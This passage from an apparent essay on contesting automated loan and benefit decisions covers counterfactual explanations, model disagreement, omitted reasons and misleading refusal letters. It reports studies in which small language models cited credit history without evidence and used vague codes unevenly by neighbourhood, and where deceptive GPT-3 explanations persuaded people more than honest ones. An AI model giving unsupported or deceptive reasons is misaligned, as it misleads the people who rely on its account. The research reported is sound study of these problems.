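The same change can also be harder for one person than for another. The distance formula compares a change with the variation among other applicants, which is weak evidence of how hard the change would be for this one. Barocas and colleagues point out that a year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. Neither figure accounts for whether the applicant is ill, cares for a parent or needs the health insurance that comes with a different job. A lender could respect applicants' choices better by collecting all this information and tailoring its advice, but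 doing so would invade their privacy.

In some models, increasing a value helps an applicant only up to a point. A model might favour people who have spent two to four years in their job over those who have stayed for five or more, so an applicant advised to stay longer could be rejected again if they wait too long to reapply. There may also be more than two outcomes. Advice on how to get a loan at a high interest rate may not help someone who wants a low one, and the lender could base its advice on the outcome that earns it the most.

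Finally, the lender may replace the model before the person applies again. In the loan case, the bank raised its limit from 35% to 40% over the summer. An applicant who had spent those months trying to reach a verified income of €2,000 would have learned in October that €1,750 was enough. If the bank had lowered the limit instead, €2,000 would not have been enough. Wachter and colleagues suggest that organisations could keep using the old model for that person, or promise the better outcome to anyone who makes the stated change within a set time. A promise would protect applicants, but it could oblige a bank to lend on old terms during a recession. A short deadline would limit that risk but exclude people who need years to make the change.

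### Recourse and contesting

The advice so far concerns recourse. To contest the refusal, the applicant needs to be told the income on record ("we recorded your income as €1,900") rather than the shortfall ("you needed €100 more a month").

The independence assumption causes much less trouble when the change is a correction to the data. A raise may come with a new job, but correcting a typing error in the income field doesn't change the person's job or debts. Wachter and colleagues defend the assumption partly for this reason, because they want people to use counterfactuals to check their data for mistakes.

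The two purposes can also require different counterfactuals. Advice for a future application should leave out features that people cannot change, but someone who suspects discrimination needs to know about exactly those features. In a test on law students' records, Wachter and colleagues searched for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. For both of the Black students in their example, the nearest change included being white, which shows that race affected the prediction. Race could still have mattered if it had not appeared, because the search reports only some of the changes that would work.

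Huang and Grote add that recourse assumes cooperation, while contesting sets the person against an organisation that may prefer to keep its error hidden. They distinguish evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and say an explanation needs to provide only the first kind to support contesting. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify overturning the decision.

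### What it means for a decision to be correct

Freiesleben and colleagues compare the decision a person received with two standards. In the table, 1 means approval, and *τ* is the lowest probability of repayment the bank accepts. The invented bank refuses anyone whose estimated default risk is above 0.20, so its *τ* is 0.80.

| Decision | Definition | Meaning for a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | *d*\*(*i*) = *y* | Approve if person *i* would in fact repay (*y* = 1) |
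| Epistemically correct | *d*(*x*) = 1 if *p*(*x*) > *τ* | Approve if the true probability of repayment, given the true facts *x*, is high enough |
| Actual | *d̂*(*x̃*) = 1 if *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ* | Approve if the model's estimate, given the recorded facts *x̃*, is high enough |

"Normatively" refers to the bank's aim of lending to people who will repay, not to morality in general. A bank that lends to someone with a high salary and few debts makes an epistemically correct decision even if that person later loses their job and defaults. The decision is then normatively incorrect, but the bank could not have known that when it made the loan.

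The 35% rule involves no probability, but the same comparison works, because the rule would have approved the applicant at their true income. Nobody can observe whether the applicant would have repaid, because the bank never made the loan.

These definitions use standards the organisation has already accepted, so it can't easily dismiss a complaint. They don't cover complaints about the standards themselves, such as a claim that the 35% limit is unfair.

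### Errors somewhere near the person's case

People often judge an explanation by common sense, expecting similar applicants to get similar decisions and a higher income to help. If an explanation conflicts with such an expectation, the model seems wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even when the expectation is right, the conflict shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near the person's case, so the decision about that person may still be correct.

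Their counterexamples use a single feature *x* between 0 and 1. The true probability of repayment equals *x*, and the cutoff for approval is 0.5. The model's estimate is 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5 and 2 − 2*x* otherwise, so it approves everyone with *x* between 0.25 and 0.75. The table adapts the three cases, which cover counterfactuals, LIME's weighted sums and Anchors' if-then rules.

| Explanation | Person's case | What looks wrong | Where the error is |
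|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.20, refused | Someone at 0.26 gets approval | The approval at 0.26 is wrong, and the refusal is right |
| LIME | 0.60, approved | The estimate falls as *x* rises | The estimate is 0.80 instead of 0.60, but the approval is right |
| Anchor | 0.55, approved | The rule approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75 | The approvals below 0.5 are wrong, but this one is right |

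A decision tree trained on German credit records refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. Asking for more money should hardly make someone safer to lend to. But the tree was right for only 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right for 70%. An explanation like this is a better reason to replace the model than to reverse one refusal.

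Despite the proofs, these explanations can still help someone with a complaint. An applicant who could have got the loan by asking for 38 more has a strong case for a review, the weaker standard Huang and Grote use. The reviewer would then need other evidence to decide whether the refusal was right.

### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of stronger evidence. The most contentious is disagreement among models. A bank that retrains its credit model with other reasonable settings may get a model that is equally accurate overall but decides some applicants' cases differently. If the bank has no reason to prefer the original model, those applicants can object that an arbitrary choice decided their case.

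Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 30 approve an applicant while 70 refuse. If approval is correct, 70% of the models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 30% are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person:

Pr(wrong) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

This evidence is weaker than it may seem. The minimum can never exceed 50%, so the formula alone cannot show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. It also gives 10% whether 90 models agree with the bank's refusal or 90 disagree with it, although the applicant surely has a better complaint in the second case. The proof also assumes that the recorded facts are correct.

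Models disagree more often about some cases than others. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) trained 78 similarly accurate models to predict whether people released from prisons in Catalonia would reoffend. The models gave different weights to the same facts, yet all 78 made the same prediction for nearly 70% of people. Their predictions differed mostly for people close to the cutoff.

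Singh and Castillo recommend giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the models produces, which they describe as a "built-in appeal". Compared with the average of ten single models, this policy reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly classed as future reoffenders from 43.0% to 27.8%, but increased the share of reoffenders it missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. They justify the policy with the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant, and accept that it reduces public safety.

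That principle is harder to apply to loans, because an approval also harms a borrower who cannot repay. A rule that approves anyone whom at least one model approves would become more lenient with every model the bank added, so someone would have to decide how many to train.

A bank could also remove the evidence by making its models agree. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) tested an algorithm that adjusts competing models until their predictions are almost identical. The adjustment may improve the models, but an applicant close to the cutoff could no longer point to a disagreement between them, even though the models could still be wrong about that person.

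Disagreement between models about a score may not change the decision. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective US university. They showed admissions officers a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. The models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but showing officers the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. In the loan case, too, the 35% rule would have led to refusal even if a hundred other credit models had given the applicant better scores.

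When models give different outcomes for the same application, the bank should review the decision more closely, but should rarely reverse it automatically. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that, in medicine, combining several models and letting them abstain reduced arbitrary predictions and improved accuracy. A bank could likewise send these applications to a well-informed reviewer. If nearly all the other models would have approved the applicant, the bank should have to explain why it relied on the one that rejected the application.

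### Wrong figures

Incorrect facts about the person are much better grounds for reversal when correcting them changes the outcome. The loan applicant could show this with bank statements for the third account and one rerun of the model with €2,600 as the input. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a decision is epistemically incorrect, assuming the model itself is correct. An organisation that uses the model to make its decisions would find it awkward to deny that assumption.

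The assumption is less safe when the model learned from faulty data. Suppose the bank trained its credit model on incomes from the same tool, which often missed accounts. The model would have learned how people with a recorded income of €1,900 repay, many of whom earned more. A corrected figure of €2,600 would make this applicant look safer than they are, because the model would compare them with people whose recorded incomes were still too low. The bank would have to correct the training data as well. The 35% rule does not have this problem, since nobody derived it from the tool's past figures.

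### Overlooked facts

A decision can also be wrong because the model's input leaves out something important. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating on an essay who has early drafts and a version history. The software's verdict may be reasonable given the submitted text, but a professor who sees the drafts should reach a different one.

They support this with a proof that ideal models make no more wrong decisions when they use additional facts. The proof works for a cutoff of 50%, so it may not hold for lenders that use a higher one. Suppose 200 applicants each appear to have an 85% chance of repaying. With *τ* at 0.80, the bank approves them all, and 30 default. A new fact then shows that half of them have a 91% chance and the other half 79%. The bank now refuses the second half, 79 of whom would have repaid, and nine people in the first half default.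 The number of wrong decisions rises from 30 to 88.

A cutoff of 0.80 implies that a default costs the bank four times as much as a missed good loan. On that scale, the extra fact reduces the cost of the bank's errors from 120 to 115. More evidence therefore helps the bank meet its own goals, but it does not always reduce the number of people the bank wrongly refuses.

Overlooked facts are also the hardest evidence to use. A model has no input for an essay's version history, so nobody can rerun the case with it included to see what difference it makes. The person has to explain why the fact matters, and someone with authority to change the decision has to assess it. A written exception makes this much easier. An applicant who proves ten years with the same employer under clause 7.6 does not have to persuade anyone that long employment makes repayment more likely.

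### The errors that counterfactuals miss

Huang and Grote test counterfactual explanations on similar failures. In their invented example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because of an error in her recorded debt-to-income ratio. She would notice the error if the bank told her which ratio would have passed, since her actual ratio is already lower. But the search for a counterfactual might select a different feature, and then she would learn nothing about the error. Showing her the recorded data would be simpler and more reliable.

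In another example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. It would not have predicted this if he ate meat. Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so the model's assumption about his diet is flawed. The reason still seems sensible because vegan diets often contain little iron, and only someone who knows about both the diet and the disease could spot the flaw from the counterfactual.

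Detecting discrimination may require many counterfactuals. An employer might reject a Black woman who would have got an interview if both her race and sex were different, but not if only one were. With four protected characteristics, each with one alternative, there are 15 combinations of changes to check. An employer that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose could leave out the one that reveals the discrimination.

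### Letting people test their own questions

Huang and Grote therefore propose that people should be able to choose their own changes and test them on the model a limited number of times. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar access and argue that the GDPR's rights to an explanation and to contest a decision may already require it, although the regulation does not mention test queries. The CJEU has suggested that a counterfactual might be a sufficient explanation, but this would give people less control because the company would choose the change.

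In the loan case, the applicant could enter €2,600 as their verified income and see the recommendation change to approval. They would need access to the whole pipeline, because the credit model alone would return a passing score both before and after the change. They should see the recorded data first. Otherwise they might assume that the bank already had the right income and use their queries to test their credit history.

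One objection is that the answers could reveal the model. If the lender in the two-feature example returned exact scores, someone who knew the model was a weighted sum could work out the whole formula from three queries. Returning only "approve" or "refuse" would reveal much less, and a few answers about a very complex model may reveal almost nothing about other cases. But with a limit of five queries per person, 1,000 applicants who share their answers still have 5,000. Answers can also expose information about the people in the training data, and Huang and Grote note that the methods for preventing this work only if the number of queries is limited. A stricter limit protects the company and those people better, but makes an applicant more likely to run out of queries before finding the error.

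Another objection is that people could game the system. The invented bank's income tool adds up payments into an applicant's accounts. Someone who learned that €2,000 would pass could have a friend send them €100 a month and quietly return it, which would not improve their ability to repay. Huang and Grote warn that people who are already well off find such strategies easier, so the access could increase inequality. The risk is smaller when someone contests a past decision, because the bank can ask for evidence that the new figure was true at the time. The bank could allow queries freely but reverse a refusal only with that evidence.

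People may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a US job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after personality tests. He knew his diagnosis but may not have realised it was relevant to the tests. Huang and Grote suggest providing case workers who know the law, the field and earlier complaints. A case worker could have advised Behm to ask whether a better test result would have got him an interview. This would cost far more than generating a counterfactual automatically, and they leave open how much an organisation should have to spend.

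## How explanations mislead the people who receive them

Few applicants will run test queries or read a decision record. Most will have only a letter, which can mislead them even when every sentence in it is true.

### A true statement about the score

The bank's statement about the invented applicant's score was true, but anyone who reads "short credit history" in a refusal letter will assume it caused the refusal.

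US notices can lead to this mistake even when the listed reasons are correct. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2025), a lender must disclose the applicant's credit score if it was a factor in the refusal, however little it counted. Someone refused mainly because of high debts may see a mediocre score on the same page and spend a year trying to improve it.

People are also less likely to question a reason they already expected. Participants in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) favoured explanations that were easy to accept given what they already knew or believed. Most people know that lenders consider credit history, so an applicant is less likely to question it as the reason for a refusal than a reason that seems unrelated to lending.

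Language models can give such expected reasons without any evidence. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 8,373 real mortgage applications that US lenders had refused. The models could approve or refuse each application, and chose reasons for refusal from nine standard codes. The prompts contained no credit history, but a model adapted for finance still cited it in 52.6% of its refusals for majority-Black areas of Georgia, and in 45.9% when the researchers presented the same applications as coming from mostly White areas. An applicant given this reason might search their credit file for an error that had nothing to do with the refusal.

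### Omitted and vague reasons

Fixing the one reason given in a letter may not be enough to reverse a refusal, as with the family refused public housing. Arunkumar V found that this problem is built into many rule systems. In six of the seven systems studied, people refused for several reasons would still have been refused at least 95% of the time if they had fixed only one. Of the models' explanations that stated one reason completely and correctly, 37% did not give the person enough information to reverse the refusal.

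A refusal letter sometimes gives a reason the claimant can fix but omits another that they can't, so they may waste months on a change that won't help. Under the three sets of benefit rules, between 45% and 86% of refusals with several reasons rested partly on facts the claimant could not reasonably change, such as citizenship. These figures count every possible combination of facts equally, so they don't show how often this happens to real claimants.

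US law is meant to prevent such omissions. Shanklin and colleagues quote the official commentary on credit notices, which says a lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the decision. However, Barocas and colleagues note that neither the statutes nor the regulation clearly defines a principal reason, and notices list at most four reasons. If five separate rules each required refusal, the applicant could fix all four listed problems and still be refused.

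A vague reason can hide a wrong figure, as "excessive obligations in relation to income" would in the loan case. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) gives a standard US reason code as an example: "too many bankcards with high balance compared to credit limit". The code leaves out how many cards are too many and how high the balances were, so someone with two cards might not realise that the lender's file lists five.

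The vaguest code is "Other". In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, a Mistral model used it in 51.3% of refusals for mostly Hispanic areas of New York, but in 7.7% when the same applications appeared to come from mostly White areas. "Other" was significantly more common for minority areas in 20 of 60 comparisons, and telling the models to be fair raised this to 35. The models were much smaller than those a lender would probably use, and the prompts lacked information that real underwriters have, which may have made the neighbourhood count for more.

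### Causes and promises

Suppose a model predicts salaries and has learned that people who rent penthouses earn more. The model would have predicted a higher salary for Tom if he rented a penthouse, but renting one would not get him a raise.

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether people confuse what would change a model's prediction with what would change the real outcome. They asked 93 people to advise a friend called Tom, who wanted to earn more. One group heard nothing about AI, another saw a model's prediction of Tom's salary, and a third also saw a counterfactual explanation for each of nine factors, including an advanced degree, expensive haircuts and an office plant. The third group recommended the changes more strongly than either of the other groups, although it did not rate the factors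 as better predictors than the second group did.

The effect was fairly small, but it appeared again in a second experiment with 271 people. Some of them read a short note explaining that the correlations AI systems learn may not be causal. Among people who saw the counterfactual explanations, those who read the note made weaker recommendations, similar to the recommendations of people who saw only the prediction.

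Changing a feature can change a lender's decision even if it has no effect on the applicant's ability to repay. If a model favours people with a landline, installing one might get an applicant a loan they can't afford.

Applicants may also read advice as a promise. "An income of €2,000 would have been enough" describes a past decision, but the applicant may conclude that €2,000 will be enough next time. That can be wrong even if the rules stay the same. Arunkumar V asked 13 language models to explain refusals to the person concerned, then applied their advice exactly as written. The advice led to approval in only 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model.

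The form of the advice may matter too. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactuals that gave a single value and ones that gave a range. Only the ranges improved people's understanding of the model and their trust in it, compared with no explanation. A bank using a range could write "€2,000 or more, if your repayments stay at €700", which also states a condition the applicant might otherwise miss. But the participants were using a model's predictions, not receiving decisions about themselves. Extra trust would also harm an applicant if the advice were wrong.

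### Detail that makes a decision seem deserved

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the US bar exam and everyone else would pass. They showed 83 people its predictions for eight candidates and asked whether each candidate would pass. One group saw only the candidates' profiles and a note on who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's data and profiles of similar candidates. All this information was correct, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

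The people who saw the most detail agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. They also trusted it more, giving it an average rating of 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the group that saw the least detail. In the group that saw the least, 12 of 28 people reported a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in the other two groups. Nobody fully worked out how the model made its predictions. Its accuracy of 93.7%, which may have sounded impressive, was lower than the 94.8% it would have achieved by predicting that everyone would pass.

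The sample was small, and the participants were judging strangers. If the model predicted that a candidate would fail, that candidate would have more reason to look for a flaw, but no better information for finding one.

Even an explanation with no useful content can satisfy people. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practise choosing the best age for someone to claim US retirement benefits. After each attempt, one group got no explanation, one got an empty explanation and one got a useful one. An empty explanation might state that claiming at 70 would pay the most over time, while a useful one added that the person was likely to live long, so waiting for higher monthly payments made sense.

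In a later test without explanations, people who had received useful ones were wrong by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for those who had received empty ones and 2.87 for those who had received none. Yet people were equally satisfied with the software whether its explanations were useful or empty. A bank that asks customers how much they like its letters may therefore learn little about whether the letters help.

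A feeling of understanding can also increase trust. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised people's ratings of their understanding and trust, and the rise in perceived understanding accounted for nearly all of the rise in trust. People rated their own understanding, which may differ from how well they actually understood.

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), 1,192 people rated news headlines before and after reading explanations by GPT-3, a model far weaker than today's. The deceptive explanations were more convincing than the honest ones and could strengthen belief in false headlines.

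Those participants were using AI advice, but other studies have asked about decisions like the bank's. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) describes a pilot in which people read about another applicant's refused loan. Their average rating of how fairly the lender had informed the applicant was 2.79 when the explanation listed only the features used, 3.33 when it added the features' importance, and 3.92 when it also included counterfactuals. Ratings of the decision procedure also rose, from 3.28 to 3.91.

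The fuller explanations may have deserved their higher ratings, since they told the applicant more. But people may also treat a clear explanation as evidence of a fair decision. Participants in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) often equated "understandable" decisions with fair ones. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes research in which explanations resembling an external certificate or audit raised perceived fairness more than simpler or more technical ones did. If the bank's letter mentioned an independent audit of its credit model, the applicant might be less inclined to question the refusal, even though the auditor had never seen their file.

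### Error, selection and deception

The bank's misleading letter could be an honest error. Perhaps a programmer connected the letter-writing software to the credit model before the bank added the income check, and nobody noticed the problem. If the bank instead ran several attribution methods and sent the result least likely to bring a complaint, it would be choosing an explanation for its convenience, even if it could defend each result. If employees knew that the 35% rule had caused the refusal and gave another reason anyway, the letter would be deliberate deception.

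Asurity's *Accuracy of Adverse Action Notices* describes a US credit card lender that suspected an Armenian fraud ring. Internal messages showed that its employees gave false reasons when they refused applications over possible credit abuse. Shanklin and colleagues warn that a lender could similarly give an innocuous reason to hide a refusal based on a protected characteristic, such as race.

It is harder to prove that a company chose an explanation because it was convenient, since every explanation it considered may be technically sound. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable when the company and the affected person have opposing interests. A developer looking for faults in a model wants an accurate explanation, but a bank may prefer one that is difficult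 to contest.

One argument is that a complicated model usually has no single true reason for its output. Each explanation method measures something different, and the company chooses the method, its settings, the comparison data and the model itself. The company can therefore pick the explanation that suits it, and outsiders have no correct explanation to compare with the one they are given.

In an example from one study, four methods gave markedly different explanations of the same prediction for the same person. In the same study, each applicant in a German credit dataset had more than 100 counterfactuals. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for a second model that had made the same decision.

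Bordt and colleagues also question whether explanations build trust. People learn to trust an adviser whose explanations repeatedly turn out to be right, so an adviser who expects to be consulted again has an incentive to be honest. An applicant who receives a single letter has no such history to rely on.

The argument is strong for attributions from complicated models, but weaker for the rest of a pipeline. The income tool returned €1,900 and the search returned clause 7.3, and the bank cannot change either result by choosing another explanation method. It could still leave these facts out of the letter, but anyone with the decision record could show what was missing. Fixing the attribution method and comparison group in advance would also limit the bank's choices. A change in the stated reason does not by itself prove that the bank selected it, because some attributions vary from run to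 run.

Bordt and colleagues add that an inspector who can query the system should ignore the company's explanations and test its decisions directly. That is good advice for a regulator looking for discrimination across thousands of cases, but the loan applicant has only one case and needs to know which income figure to dispute.

### Evidence from real notices

Agarwal and colleagues cite an analysis of the reasons US lenders reported for denying mortgages, based on confidential data from 2018 to 2021. Lenders cited "Other" more often and insufficient collateral less often for applicants of colour than for comparable White applicants. The data do not show whether the reasons were true.

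Examiners have also found faulty notices. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, they suggested that lenders document their reasons in enough detail, test updates to automated disclosure systems, train underwriters and have a second person review every notice. A second reviewer who checked the letter only against the credit model would not have caught the invented bank's false reason.

Credit decisions confuse many customers. In a survey of 2,199 cardholders reported in PYMNTS's *63% of Cardholders Don't Understand Credit Limit Decisions*, a third felt that at least one decision about them in the past three years had been unfair. Among subprime borrowers, the share was nearly 60%. The survey cannot show which decisions were wrong.

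A regulator could measure how often refusal letters mislead people by comparing a random sample of them with the records of the decisions. Complaint figures would be a poor substitute, because someone who believes a false reason may see nothing to complain about.

### What to put in the letter

The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), since withdrawn, described one purpose of credit notices as helping people correct lenders' mistakes. A notice can do this only if it contains something the person can check. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) distinguishes between receiving no explanation and receiving one that the person cannot verify or challenge. It also identifies the problem of having evidence but nowhere to submit it, so the notice should explain how to request a review.

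The table shows what the invented bank could write.

| Part of the letter | Text |
|---|---|
| Reason | We refused your loan because repayments of €700 a month would be 36.8% of your verified income of €1,900. Our limit is 35%. |
| Source | An automated check counted payments into your accounts ending 204 and 881. |
| What to do | If we missed any income, send us a bank statement and we will review the decision. |
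| Deciding step | An AI system recommended refusal, and an employee confirmed it without checking the income figure. Your credit score was acceptable. |
| Uncertainty | We ran your case 50 times. The AI system recommended refusal 47 times and referral to a specialist three times. |
| Future applications | A verified income of €2,000 would have met the 35% limit. This is not a promise, as our rules may change. |

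The first three parts would fit on the front page and the others on the back, with the full policy clause available on request. This layout lets the bank keep the opening short without leaving anything out. Arunkumar V found that limiting explanations to two to four sentences can itself cause omissions. Removing the limit raised the share of explanations that passed the main test by 10 to 25 percentage points for three small models. Addressing the explanation to the person instead of an audit log made almost no difference.

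*Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) argues that people need an explanation of the process in order to contest a decision. In this letter, the row about the deciding step provides one. If that row left out the words "without checking the income figure", it would make the review seem more careful than it was.

BEUC wants organisations to send explanations under the AI Act without waiting for a request. If an organisation believes it owes no explanation, BEUC would require it to give its reasons within a short, fixed period. An automatic letter matters for the loan applicant because someone with no reason to suspect an error may never ask for more information.

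### Testing letters with a planted error

A bank can test whether its letters work by giving people a fictional applicant's bank statements and refusal letter, then asking them what caused the refusal and whether anything is wrong. Some people get a case with a planted error, such as a missing account, and others get a case without one. The table shows invented figures for groups of 100 people each.

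| Reason in the letter | Found the planted error | Reported an error when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| "Short credit history" | 4 | 5 |
| "Excessive obligations in relation to income" | 15 | 12 |
| The limit and the €1,900 figure | 52 | 8 |
| The limit, the figure and the accounts counted | 83 | 7 |

The last column matters because a letter that only made people suspicious would raise both numbers. With groups of this size, the 95% margin of error for a difference between two letters is at most about 14 percentage points. The bank could therefore be confident that listing the accounts helped, but not that the second letter was better than the first.

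The test should give people a reason to care about the result. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024), people played loan applicants who could try to improve their credit level, and their bonus depended on their final account balance. A bank could similarly pay participants a bonus for getting a wrong refusal reversed. The bank should also recruit people like its real applicants, including some who find official letters hard to read.

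Measuring trust separately would show whether a letter reassures people who have missed the error. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants similarly reported both whether they thought an AI system's answer was correct and how much they trusted the system.

### Objections from deployers

Printing the income figure and the list of accounts in the letter costs a bank almost nothing, because both are already in the decision record. Other improvements are expensive, such as running each case 50 times or having an employee check every notice, and banks may object to the cost. The bank can leave the uncertainty row out of the letter unless the applicant disputes the decision. A clearer letter may also help the bank keep a customer who would have repaid the loan.

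Another objection is that detailed reasons help people game the system. Arunkumar V accepts that naming every rule could help an attacker probe a computer's access controls, but argues that for benefit claimants the harm of repeated refusals outweighs this risk. A lender that gives detailed reasons can still ask for proof of any corrected figure. Suspected fraud is harder to handle, because a specific reason might warn a criminal. The lender may not need to reveal how it detected the suspicious activity, but the case Asurity describes shows that it cannot invent another reason.

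Detailed letters can also expose private information. A partner or flatmate might open the envelope and learn the applicant's income, and a letter to one joint applicant might reveal the other's debts. The bank could send a short notice by post and put the figures behind a secure login, as long as people without internet access can get them another way. It could also send each joint applicant a separate explanation that covers only their own data.

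The last objection is that people will not read a long letter or will find it harder to understand. The experiment by Correll and colleagues partly supports this, since people who saw more information were more likely to accept a discriminatory model's predictions. But that information could not have helped them discover how the model worked, while a list of accounts can help an applicant notice that one is missing. The bank can plant an error, test whether each addition to the letter helps people find it, and remove any addition that does not.
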